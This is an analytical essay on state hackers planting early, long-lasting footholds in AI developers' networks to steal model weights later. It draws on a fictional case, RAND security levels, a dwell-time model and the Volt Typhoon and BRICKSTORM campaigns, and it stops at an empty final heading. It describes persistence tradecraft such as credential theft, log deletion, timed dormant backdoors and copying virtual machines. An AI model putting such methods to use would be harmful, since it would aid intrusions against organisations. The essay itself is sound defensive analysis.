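# State Intrusions Planted in AI Developers' Networks Before Their Models Are Valuable

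## How network intrusions work and what an AI developer has to protect

A network intrusion is unauthorized entry into an organization's computer systems. Criminals usually do it for money. Intelligence services do it to read secrets, copy technology, and sometimes to keep access they expect to need later. The security industry calls the more capable groups advanced persistent threats. These teams get into a network, work to avoid being caught, and gradually take control of more of its systems.

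Companies that train the most capable AI models hold things state hackers want, and may soon hold things they want far more. The strongest protections are expensive and slow down research, so a developer has reason to postpone them until it is about to train a model that would be dangerous if stolen. State hackers can break in years earlier, keep hidden access, and still have it when the protections are in place. How serious this threat is depends on how intrusions work and how a developer's systems are connected.

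### One intrusion from entry to theft

Larkfield is a fictional AI developer with a few hundred employees and one moderately good model. A foreign intelligence service, also fictional, wants the models Larkfield will build later.

The service begins with a recruiter. She opens a job applicant's web page, which exploits a flaw in her browser to run the service's code on her laptop. The flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the browser's maker does not know about it and so has had no days to fix it. The service could have used a cheaper method, such as tricking her into giving up her password, finding one that a colleague had left exposed, or coming in through a supplier. Experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, judged that even amateurs could get in through exposed passwords, badly configured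 systems or deception of staff.

The service can easily lose access that depends on code running on one laptop, because a restart may clear the code or the browser's maker may soon fix the flaw. So it quickly sets up other ways back in that do not depend on the original flaw, such as a second approved device on the recruiter's account. Whatever lets access survive restarts, password changes, updates and partial clean-ups is called persistence. Access that an intruder holds and can return to is called a foothold.

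The recruiter's account doesn't give the service access to anything of technical interest. But when her laptop malfunctions, an IT administrator signs in to it remotely, and the service captures his credentials. It can use them to open other machines, and on some of those it finds accounts with even wider rights. Moving from the first compromised system to others in the same organization is called lateral movement. By now the service has stopped using its own malware and works with Larkfield's remote-support tools under the administrator's name, a practice called living off the land. This makes detection much harder, because the service's activity appears in the logs as an administrator's normal work.

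For the next two years, the service does little except check every few weeks that its footholds still work. It could copy Larkfield's current model, but the model is not worth much and a large transfer might set off an alarm. Larkfield has not noticed the intrusion, so the dwell time, the time between when an intruder enters and when the intruder is discovered, keeps growing.

In the third year, Larkfield trains a far stronger model. The service comes back through a foothold it has held since the beginning, finds the servers that hold the model, and copies it out. If Larkfield notices, it has to evict the intruder, which means closing every route by which it could return, not just the recruiter's account.

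Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of how to protect AI models from theft, gave much the same outline in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). An attacker runs code on an employee's computer, moves to the company's servers, reaches the model and sends out a copy. His outline doesn't include a waiting period, because the attacker doesn't need one if a model worth stealing is already on the servers.

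That is ordinary theft, in which the intruder takes what is there and leaves. The victim can lose only what its network held at the time, and better security installed afterwards works normally against the next thief. Larkfield suffered pre-positioning, in which an intruder gains access and keeps it for a later purpose. The most often cited case is Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state campaign inside American infrastructure networks. An intruder of this kind may find a network worth entering even if it holds nothing valuable, and the victim learns little from finding nothing missing. The two kinds of intrusion can begin identically. A thief who finds little may decide to stay, and an intruder who is pre-positioning may also steal documents.

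*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) states that most advanced persistent threats last for years before anyone discovers them. It cites a study of how long zero-day flaws survive for this claim, which is related to how long intruders go undetected (dwell time) but is not the same measure.

### The systems inside an AI developer

Developers keep the details of their networks confidential, but the main parts are common ones.

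| System | Who and what connects to it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Office IT: laptops, email, chat, shared documents | All staff, contractors, IT support | Research plans, results, design documents, conversations |
| Identity provider | Every person at sign-in; nearly every other system relies on it | Accounts and the power to vouch for them |
| Code repositories and build systems | Researchers, engineers, automated tools, outside software | Training code; the programs that later run on the clusters |
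| Research clusters | Researchers | Experiments, smaller models, copies of large models under study |
| Large training cluster | A smaller group of engineers, automated jobs | The newest model while it is still in training |
| Servers that run finished models | Customers, through a controlled interface; operations staff | Released models |
| Cloud companies and other suppliers | Their own staff, often with administrator rights | Potentially any of the above |

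The identity provider verifies users and then issues tokens, which other services accept as proof of who someone is. An employee signs in once in the morning and can then open email, code and perhaps a research cluster. RAND lists this arrangement, called single sign-on, among the measures of even its lowest security level. It replaces dozens of weak passwords with one well-guarded check, but it also allows whoever controls the identity provider to impersonate any user.

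Code written on an office laptop can end up running on the training cluster even where no employee can sign in to the cluster from that laptop. A researcher sends a program to the repository, the build system combines it with other files into finished software, and the cluster runs the result. Much of this software also comes from outside the developer. In his 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", pointing to the long chains of outside components in the tools for training runs and to firmware on AI chips that usually goes unaudited.

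Suppliers also have access to a developer's systems. A managed service provider is an outside company that runs its clients' IT systems and has administrator access to them. A cloud company may own the building and the machines on which a model trains. In a supply-chain compromise, attackers reach a target by tampering with a supplier, product or software component that the target trusts, as Russian hackers did in 2020 through the software company SolarWinds.

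### Weights and algorithmic insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored as files, and whoever copies the files has the model. RAND estimated that the biggest models of 2024 were terabytes in size and expected them to grow. Producing the weights takes enormous amounts of computing, data and expertise. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. By the same study's figures, running a stolen copy cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). A thief also escapes the developer's controls, because nobody monitors what the copy is used for and further training can remove the refusals the developer trained in.

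Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make AI training more effective, such as a better model architecture, a way of preparing data, or a way of improving a model after its main training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival that steals an insight must still train a model to use it, but can apply it to every model it trains from then on, provided it has the chips, data and engineers.

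For a defender, weights and insights differ mainly in where they are stored. Weights are discrete files that a developer can confine to a few guarded servers, but in a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) observed that researchers' laptops sometimes still held them, which RAND's second security level already rules out. Insights are spread across code, internal documents, laptops, chat tools and people's heads. Some are only a few lines long, and an overheard phone call can be enough to reveal one. Larkfield's intruder could have collected insights from the administrator's account in its first month, without accessing a cluster.

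The strictest protection so far proposed for weights is a training enclave, a separate and tightly controlled environment where a developer trains models and keeps their weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, describes one. Model development happens on an air-gapped network, which can link several sites but has no connection to the outside. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", where only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run. Staff may not write and run programs interactively in these enclaves, and experiments devised by AI models must run elsewhere.

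Hardware at the enclave's edge also caps how much data can leave per second. This helps protect the weights because they are so large. At an arbitrary cap of one megabit per second, a single terabyte would take about three months to get out. A page of notes would take a fraction of a second, so the cap doesn't protect insights, and the draft relies on the air gap and on controls over staff and buildings for those. The design is still only on paper, and the draft lists open questions, including whether training spread over several sites could work at all under such limits.

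### RAND's five security levels

People in the field usually describe a developer's security using the scale RAND introduced in 2024. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, is defined by the attackers it should withstand, and RAND describes those attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at once | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
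| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups | About 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
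| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 experts, years of work, up to $1 billion |

The levels are cumulative, but their definitions are less confident toward the top. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and the experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo called the claim that nothing can stop a top state slightly overstated, since states are known to have wanted some information and never got it. He also said the evidence clearly rules out some experts' view that standard industry practice is enough against any state. According to Daily Sabah's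 *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, which Reuters could not confirm.

The original scale covers only weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since built a parallel scale for insights. They note that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights, which is meant to protect against foreign intelligence services, and level 2 on insights, which is meant to protect against freelance hackers.

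For pre-positioning, these definitions matter most for how they treat access that an attacker already has. RAND specifies that outside attackers at the first three levels start with no access to the organization. At the fifth, the 2026 draft standard follows RAND in assuming a state with "infrastructure and access developed over decades". It is unclear whether that includes access to the developer itself or only to the telecommunications and technology around it. Either way, the billion-dollar figure understates what such a state can use. RAND points out that states develop tools and infrastructure once and use them in many operations, so one more attack costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. A state that gained a foothold at Larkfield when nobody there was worried has likewise already paid for that access.

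## The argument that early footholds defeat later security

Larkfield could have had excellent security by its third year and still lost its model, because the intruder was already inside. The general argument is that security added shortly before a developer trains a dangerous model can work as designed and still fail to protect the model. This argument has five premises.

1. States expect some AI developers to become valuable. A state that expects nothing of a company has no reason to keep access to it.
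2. Entry is cheapest before a developer's defenses are strong. On the RAND scale of Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, the cost of a successful operation can rise from at most $1 million against an SL2 network to as much as $1 billion against an SL4 one.
3. A foothold can last longer than a developer needs to build strong security.
4. Removing an intruder is uncertain, and so is proving that the intruder has gone.
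5. An intruder can carry a foothold into the new secure environment, for instance in code, accounts or equipment that the developer brings over from the old one.

People who accept only some of these can still accept part of the argument.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| States have reason to break into AI developers now | Developers will become valuable; early entry is cheap |
| A developer may strengthen its security with an intruder already inside | The same two, and footholds last long enough |
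| Better security on the existing network may not shut the intruder out | The same three, and removal is uncertain |
| Even a new, separate training enclave may not protect the weights | All five |

The claim about the enclave is the most alarming and also the easiest to dispute, because it depends on every premise being true. It also concerns only weights, since an intruder can keep collecting algorithmic insights without reaching the enclave.

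The argument depends on an easily overlooked premise, that investigators cannot reliably remove an intruder. If they could, Larkfield could hire them a month before its big training run, and an old foothold would mean only some expense and a few weeks of disruption. But when a search finds nothing, the network may be clean or the intruder may have hidden well, and Larkfield has to decide whether to start training without knowing which.

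### How this differs from the point that security takes years

The more common argument for acting early is that strong security needs special buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to put in place, so a developer that starts late will not be ready when it trains a dangerous model.

The foothold problem and the lead-time problem are separate. If Larkfield could buy SL5 security and install it over a weekend, the lead-time problem would disappear, but the intruder would still have the administrator's credentials. If Larkfield instead knew that its network was clean, it would still need years to build an enclave.

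Evidence against the argument about lead times may therefore not weaken the argument about footholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers could make some security improvements relatively quickly with coordinated effort, although closing the gaps would take substantial investment. Quick improvements make lead times less of a worry, but they help against footholds only if they are in place before the intruder gets in, or if they happen to expose one who is already there.

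The two arguments also support different spending. Someone worried about lead times wants a developer to plan its enclave now and order whatever takes longest to arrive, while someone worried about footholds cares at least as much about defending the ordinary office network this year, because an intruder would get in there. A developer could design an excellent facility for the end of the decade but leave its laptops and sign-in system poorly defended until then, which would address only the concern about lead times.

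### Who has argued for acting early

Most well-known calls for early security at AI developers are based on how long security takes to build, and they come close to the foothold argument only in places.

In the 2022 forum post *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim wrote that security isn't "easy to tack on later" and urged laboratories to build firm foundations before threats grew. At the time, Ladish worked on security at the AI developer Anthropic and Heim worked on AI governance. They reasoned that an AI system depends on so many laptops, cloud services and outside components that protecting it takes extraordinary effort. They did not suggest that an attacker might get in early and wait. A commenter doubted that espionage mattered much, since little of the research that advances AI spreads that way. That was a fair point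 when laboratories published most of their methods, but it has become weaker since the leading ones stopped.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can, within a few years. He conceded that stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China much, but he thought that protecting the weights of a future AGI would take many years of preparation, including new hardware and several rounds of trial and error. In his view, a developer that started late would have to choose between handing its model to China and losing its lead while it caught up on security. He also thought that imposing extreme measures "from a standing start" would slow research far more than adding them step by step.

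Aschenbrenner set a much earlier deadline for protecting algorithmic secrets. He argued that laboratories were already working out the methods that would produce AGI, so those methods needed the strongest protection years before the weights did. His argument is about ordinary theft, but it strengthens the case for worrying about footholds, because a state that breaks in to steal methods can keep its access and use it later to steal weights.

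Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI come closest to the full argument in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which considers how the United States might run a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former operators of state hacking campaigns. Their line that "security can't be bolted on later" is mostly about lead times, and the sentences after it concern construction and chip design. But they also warn that a project built from existing supply-chain components could have Chinese "trojan horses" deep inside its data centers. This applies to hardware the premise that a foothold can be carried into the new environment. They don't see it as a reason to give up, because they think mitigations exist, though with tradeoffs.

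Harris and Harris also report a scenario from national security professionals they interviewed. An American laboratory gets close to superintelligence, and China notices, steals what it needs to reproduce the work, and then quietly sabotages the laboratory. This requires China to be able to get in as soon as it notices. Harris and Harris do not say whether it would break in then or use access it already had, but existing access would be faster. They believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory already. If they are right, states do have reason to enter, and the remaining question is whether developers can get them out.

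In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written for the Institute for Progress, Nevo proposes a national program to prepare the strongest protections (SL5). He judges that if US security came to depend on AI systems tomorrow, the country would be years away from being able to protect them against hostile states. He wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 now, so that developers could raise their security quickly if AI became strategically important. He calls this optionality. Developers would not necessarily use all the tools straight away, which avoids slowing research before anyone is sure that the danger is real.

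Nevo's plan is a good answer to the lead-time problem, but it is vulnerable to early footholds. If a developer deploys its security tools only when its models become dangerous, it may be deploying them on a network that an intruder entered years before. For example, Nevo suggests small prototype facilities that could serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to need protection. Until the move, any such model would have been on the older, weaker network, where an intruder could have copied it. Nevo does mention that a foreign adversary might plant backdoors, hidden ways into a system, for use in wartime. He uses this to explain why companies spend too little on security, since such a backdoor does them no harm in peacetime, but he doesn't apply it to his own timetable.

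### A calculation with assumed numbers

How much early footholds matter depends on how long they last. A simple model shows which facts affect the result most, but all of its inputs are assumptions, and measured dwell times vary widely.

Suppose footholds in Larkfield's network have a half-life of 400 days, so that Larkfield finds half of them within 400 days, half of the rest within the next 400, and so on. The chance that a foothold survives for *t* days is then (1/2)^(*t*/400), which is about 28 percent for two years (730 days).

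A careful intruder would set up more than one foothold. If it has three, and Larkfield's chance of finding each doesn't depend on whether it finds the others, the chance that all three disappear within two years is 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72, or about 37 percent. The intruder therefore has about a 63 percent chance of keeping at least one.

Assuming that each foothold is found independently favors the intruder, because finding one usually starts an investigation that could expose the others. The opposite extreme is to assume that finding any one foothold exposes them all. The table gives the chance that the intruder still has access after two years under each assumption.

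| Half-life of a foothold | One foothold | Three, found independently | Three, where finding one exposes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 0.6% | 2% | Almost zero |
| 200 days | 8% | 22% | Under 0.1% |
| 400 days | 28% | 63% | 2% |
| 800 days | 53% | 90% | 15% |
| 1,600 days | 73% | 98% | 39% |

Only the ratio between the waiting time and the half-life matters, so the figures for a half-life of 200 days also apply to a four-year wait with a half-life of 400 days.

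Extra footholds can help or hurt the intruder, because each one gives it another chance to keep access and gives Larkfield another chance to discover the intrusion. Suppose that whenever Larkfield finds a foothold, there is a 50 percent chance that its investigators uncover all the others. If each foothold has a half-life of 400 days, an intruder with three has about a 22 percent chance of lasting two years, compared with 28 percent for an intruder with only one. Three are better than one only if the chance of a full clean-up is below roughly 40 percent. A developer that investigates every discovery thoroughly therefore removes most of the advantage of having several footholds, even if it gets no faster at finding the first one. Three footholds that all rely on the same administrator's account are also no better than one, since a single password reset may remove them all.

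The model assumes that every foothold is equally hard to find, which probably makes it too optimistic for the defender. Suppose instead that half of all footholds are careless, with a half-life of 100 days, and half are well hidden, with a half-life of about 4,300 days. Larkfield would still find half of them within 400 days, but about 45 percent would survive two years, because most of those left would be well hidden. Statistics from real cases share this problem, since they include only intrusions that somebody found. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish argued that most state attacks are never detected, because most of the names on leaked American target lists never appear in public reports of breaches. That comparison somewhat overstates how many attacks go undetected, because some victims find an intruder and keep quiet.

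Better security during the wait can make a foothold less likely to survive. If Larkfield installs good monitoring after the first year and the half-life falls from 400 days to 100, a single foothold has only about a 4 percent chance of lasting the full two years, and the chance that at least one of three independent footholds lasts is about 12 percent. The premise that footholds outlast the building of strong security is therefore much more plausible if the new measures only make entry harder. Stronger passwords and stricter hiring checks do little to reveal someone who is already inside, but a team that watches for odd behavior by administrators might find them.

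The model also leaves out re-entry. An intruder who loses a foothold can often come back the same way while the defenses are still weak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND estimate that zero-days stay out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after an exploit developer finds them. The same flaw may therefore still work after the victim has removed the intruder.

An early foothold can be worth buying even if it is unlikely to last. If it would save a state $100 million on a later operation, a 28 percent chance of keeping it is worth $28 million, and a 2 percent chance is worth $2 million. Both are more than the $1 million or so that entry might cost today, though the state also has to consider the risk that discovery would lead the developer to improve its security sooner.

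### Three objections

One objection is that attackers can't know which company will matter. In 2018, few people would have identified today's leading developers, and some did not exist yet. Ladish points out that attacks are expensive for states. Each use of a zero-day risks exposing it, and a replacement can cost millions of dollars, so states have to choose their targets carefully.

But a state that doesn't know which company will become important can enter several, which costs more but doesn't lower its chance of keeping access to the one that does. If it places one foothold in each of ten promising companies and one of them becomes important, the chance that it still has access there after two years is the same 28 percent. At up to $1 million each, the ten entries would cost up to $10 million, about what RAND allows for one standard operation by a leading state. Against weakly defended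 companies, a state can also use cheap methods and save its zero-days. States already enter many networks and choose their targets later. In the SolarWinds operation, as Nevo described it to Rodriguez and Harris, Russian hackers placed backdoors in 18,000 organizations and then picked more than 200 to exploit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly point out that when a state plants its own agents in companies, it can use ones it trained long before it chose the target.

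The objection is strongest for developers that do not exist yet. A state cannot break into the network of a company that will be founded next year, although it may be able to compromise the company's future founders, code or suppliers now. The objection is much weaker for the current leaders, because they are already easy to identify.

A second objection is that fast-growing companies replace their laptops, tools and servers so often that footholds don't last. If replacement alone removes half of the remaining footholds each year, the chance that a single one lasts two years falls from 28 percent to 7 percent, and the chance that at least one of three independent footholds lasts that long falls from 63 percent to 20 percent.

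Public sources make it hard to tell whether AI developers replace their systems fast enough to remove early footholds. The nearest evidence is Ladish's account that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, and a new team of that size will probably rebuild a good deal. But replacing a laptop only removes the malware on it. A stolen account works just as well on the new laptop, and migrations usually copy accounts, permissions and code deliberately. Rapid growth also gives an intruder cover, because unfamiliar names and unusual activity look normal at a company where half the staff arrived this year. Replacement therefore works well against footholds on individual machines but poorly against those in accounts, suppliers or code, which a patient intruder will prefer.

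The third objection comes from Aschenbrenner himself. In 2024, he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it did not yet believe AGI was near and decisive, and so was not making its most extreme efforts. He found this reassuring because American laboratories only had to keep their security ahead of Chinese espionage as it grew. Ladish and Heim had observed two years earlier that a state acts on how valuable it thinks AI is, whatever its real value. If a state's leaders do not expect AI developers to become important, the first premise is false, and they will not spend resources on maintaining access to a developer's network.

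The concession is a weaker reply to the foothold argument than it seems. Early entry appeals to a state because it takes little effort, so AI developers need only be somewhere on its list of targets, not at the top. Aschenbrenner also thought that the laboratories were far from resistant even to ordinary economic espionage, so by his own account their security already fell short of what he wanted. A state that got in for routine reasons in 2024 could later decide that the access was very valuable. The concession does give reason to doubt the quality of early footholds. A state that cared only moderately would probably have used ordinary methods and taken less care to hide, and careless footholds disappear quickly.

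The concession is also more than two years old. By April 2025, Harris and Harris thought Chinese infrastructure investments of roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power, could be the first move in a national strategy for superintelligence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, treats model weights as priority targets for state intelligence services. Neither is direct evidence of what any government has ordered its hackers to do. But developers that were counting on low state interest should rely on it less each year, and any foothold a state planted while its interest was low may still be there.

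## How long state intruders stay: Volt Typhoon and other campaigns

Larkfield's intruder had to stay hidden for two years. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, kept access to some American networks for at least five years. The main evidence is a February 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks, wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. All three had helped victims respond to the intrusions, so their account is firsthand. Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-released it.

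### How Volt Typhoon got in and stayed in

The agencies confirmed intrusions at multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. The victims were on the US mainland and elsewhere, including Guam. Some were small organizations with weak security that provided critical services to larger ones or to important locations.

Before breaking in, the group studied each victim's network layout, security, normal staff behavior and IT staff. It may sometimes have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours so that its sign-ins would not look odd. It usually entered through internet-facing devices, such as firewalls, routers and the VPN appliances staff use to connect remotely. It exploited both zero-days and known flaws that the victim had not yet fixed.

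Once inside, the group looked for an administrator's credentials. It used them to reach the central server that stores every account's password in scrambled form, copied the password database, and probably unscrambled it on its own computers. From then on, it could sign in as almost anyone. It rarely used malware after that, relying instead on tools already on the victim's systems, and it deleted selected log entries that might have given it away.

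The group then did very little except return to check that its access still worked. At one victim, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, and at another it copied the database twice in nine months. Changing passwords regularly doesn't shut out an intruder who returns for the new ones.

### Why the agencies expected disruption

CISA and its partners judged "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt physical services, probably during a crisis or war with the United States. They inferred this from the group's behavior. Water and power companies hold few secrets that a spy would want, and the group mostly stayed quiet after stealing passwords. The documents it did take tended to cover the equipment that controls physical machinery, such as diagrams of switchgear and relays.

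The group also moved toward the control systems. Over nine months at one water utility, it reached a server next to the control network. The server held saved connection details for treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. At another victim, the group got onto one control system and could have moved to a second.

The agencies described no case of the group disrupting a service, so its purpose remains an inference, though a well-supported one. Scoop News Group reported in August 2025 that federal officials were still assessing the group's intent. Steve Casapulla, then CISA's acting chief strategy officer, said they were unsure how much disruption it was aiming for.

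Investigators would find it much harder to draw the same conclusion at an AI developer. An intruder waiting for Larkfield's future model has good reason to steal its research documents too, which would make the intruder look like an ordinary spy. Larkfield might then treat the theft as the whole intrusion and search less thoroughly for other footholds.

### Ten months at a small utility

One victim, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, has talked publicly about its experience. The utility serves two small towns northwest of Boston. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* traces the intrusion to February 2023. The utility learned of it in November 2023, when the FBI phoned.

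The call sounded like a scam, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade body for such utilities. The caller told Nick Lawler that his utility was one of about 200 victims and asked him to click on a link sent to his personal email. Lawler called the local FBI office to check and still had doubts until federal agents arrived on Monday. He could not see why anyone would care about a utility that generates no power and isn't part of the main transmission grid.

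Littleton had been installing sensors on its control network for a month or two before the call. The sensors helped confirm where the intruders had been, but the alarm came from the FBI. Federal officials then asked to keep watching the intruders to learn their methods, which left the network exposed for about another month. Afterward, the utility rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help.

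The intruders had taken data on the layout and operation of the utility's part of the grid, but no sensitive customer information. It is less clear how close they came to the controls. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-press article, they got in through a year-old firewall flaw, and divisions within the network kept them out of the control systems. Lawler, however, described a flat network in which an administrator's credentials opened everything. Dragos, which supplied the sensors, reported activity close to the control systems and listed the mixing of office and control traffic among the utility's earlier problems. Dragos published its account to promote its product, but the mixed traffic supports Lawler's version.

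The Littleton intrusion helps answer the objection that states can't tell which organizations will matter, because Volt Typhoon didn't need Littleton to be important. A group that enters about 200 organizations can include some of little value, and those are often the least able to notice an intruder.

### What officials have said since

US officials have disagreed about how well the campaign worked. The US intelligence agencies' 2025 annual threat assessment, as quoted by MeriTalk, still described Volt Typhoon as a Chinese campaign to gain access for attacks in a crisis. In July 2025, Kristina Walter of the NSA told a conference in New York, "The good news is, they really failed," according to The Record. She said the hackers had wanted to stay hidden for a very long time, but the government and private companies had found them.

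Later evidence makes this look too optimistic. In April 2026, CISA and its British counterpart warned that Volt Typhoon and other groups were disguising where their attacks came from by using many changing networks of hacked routers and cameras (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory*). In October 2026, the telecommunications company Lumen published research on one such network, which it called Silent Train. *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon had used the network for about three years and could rebuild a chain of hacked devices in under two minutes, and that Lumen had notified hundreds of victims. Lumen first spotted the network in late 2023, around the time the FBI was dismantling an earlier network of hacked routers that the group had relied on.

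Energy Department facilities and utilities have also been affected, according to sources cited in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Walter may still have been right that investigators removed the group from the networks where they found it, but the group evidently kept the people, tools and motivation to enter others.

Silent Train is three years old, but nobody has shown that intruders stayed in any one victim's network for that long. The same distinction applies to QTFY, another Chinese group, whose web domains US authorities seized in August 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, QTFY had been active since 2018 and under FBI investigation since at least 2019, but it still used zero-days to enter three Energy Department national laboratories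 in September 2024. A campaign that lasts eight years may consist of many short intrusions, but a victim that removes such a group should expect it to try again.

### BRICKSTORM and the devices nobody monitors

AI developers have more in common with the victims of BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Google's security staff described in September 2025. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) reported in *Another BRICKSTORM* that since March of that year they had investigated intrusions at American law firms, software companies, outsourcing firms and other technology companies. They attributed the campaign to UNC5221, Google's label for a group it suspects of links to China, and to closely related groups.

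The intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average, largely because they hid on firewalls, VPN appliances and the servers that manage virtual machines. These devices often can't run the security software that companies usually install on laptops and other servers to record what programs do and flag suspicious activity. Security teams also tend to leave them out of inventories and central logs, so an intruder can operate there for a long time without anyone collecting evidence of it.

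These devices also gave the intruders a way into the most sensitive accounts. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, so whoever manages it can copy it like a file. In at least two cases, the intruders copied the virtual machines running important systems, such as sign-in servers and password vaults, and extracted credentials from the copies. They never switched the copies on, so the security software installed on them never ran.

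They typically worked through one main foothold and kept two or more others as backups. In one case, they watched the victim's investigation and tried to outlast it by planting a new copy of the backdoor, with a timer that would keep it silent until a date months later. For the earlier calculation, this is a reason to doubt that finding one foothold exposes the rest.

The intruders read the email of developers and system administrators and downloaded code from internal repositories. Google's team thought this material could help the intruders find new zero-days in the victims' products, and that they were also using some victims to reach others. A company that provides software over the internet may hold its customers' data or have access to their systems (The Hacker News, 2025). Doug Bienstock, one of the Google researchers, told Assured (2025) that the intruders "really take their time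 to understand the environment they are in".

Even 393 days may be too low, because investigators can date an intrusion only from the oldest surviving evidence. In many cases, the victims' logs did not go back far enough for investigators to see how the intruders got in.

### Why the usual dwell time is only two weeks

These figures seem hard to reconcile with the best-known statistic on the subject, the median dwell time published each year by Mandiant, the Google business that investigates intrusions for clients. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) put it at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before, so half of the intrusions came to light within two weeks. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, so intruders appear to have lost most of their time to hide.

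| Dwell time | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Median for all intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data | Mandiant |
| 122 days | Median for espionage and North Korean IT worker cases in the same data | Mandiant |
| About 10 months | One Volt Typhoon victim (Littleton) | The Record |
| 393 days | Average for BRICKSTORM victims | Yoder and colleagues |
| At least 5 years | Some Volt Typhoon victims | CISA |

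The median stay mostly reflects criminal intrusions. Suppose Mandiant investigates 100 intrusions, 80 by criminals who are all discovered within a month and 20 by state spies who stay much longer. The median falls between the 50th and 51st shortest stays, both by criminals, so it would be the same whether the spies stayed for six months or six years.

Criminals also tend to reveal themselves, because a gang that locks a company's files has to demand its ransom. If criminals work faster, the median dwell time falls even if defenders are no better at finding intruders who hide. Mandiant saw the two groups diverge in 2025, with criminals seeking immediate impact and spies seeking extreme persistence. It said the median rose to 14 days largely because of long intrusions, often through the kind of unmonitored devices that BRICKSTORM used.

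The espionage median of 122 days is more relevant to Larkfield, although it includes North Koreans who obtain remote IT jobs under false identities. If every foothold had a half-life of 122 days, only about 2 percent would last two years, and about one in 32,000 would last five. That can't be right for Volt Typhoon, which had far fewer than 32,000 known victims and kept access to some of them for at least five years. An average of 393 days implies a half-life of about 272 days, if footholds disappear at a steady rate. About 16 percent would then last two years and 1 percent would last five. One percent of 200 victims is two, which is at least compatible with what the agencies found. But footholds probably vary widely in how long they last, as in the earlier example of careless and well-hidden ones.

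### The intrusions that nobody finds

These figures all leave out undiscovered intrusions. If state hackers enter 100 networks and investigators find 40 of them, the published median describes only those 40. The other 60 are probably harder to detect on average, so including them would raise the median, but nobody knows by how much. The Record reported that US officials thought any count of Volt Typhoon's victims was "likely an underestimate".

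In 34 percent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from someone else, as Littleton did. An outsider such as the FBI can usually warn a victim only if it already knows something about the group or its methods. A group that uses new methods against a few carefully chosen companies is less likely to prompt a warning, and a state that cared enough would probably approach a leading AI developer this way.

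A company founded five years ago cannot have had an intruder in its network for ten years. If young AI developers reported only short dwell times, long intrusions might not have had time to develop or be noticed.

Some undiscovered intruders take what they want and leave, and others lose access when the victim happens to replace a device. In several BRICKSTORM cases, someone had already removed the backdoor from the affected systems, and investigators found it only in old backups. Undiscovered intrusions probably include short visits as well as very long stays, and no public data shows how common each is.

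### AI tools and the cost of entry

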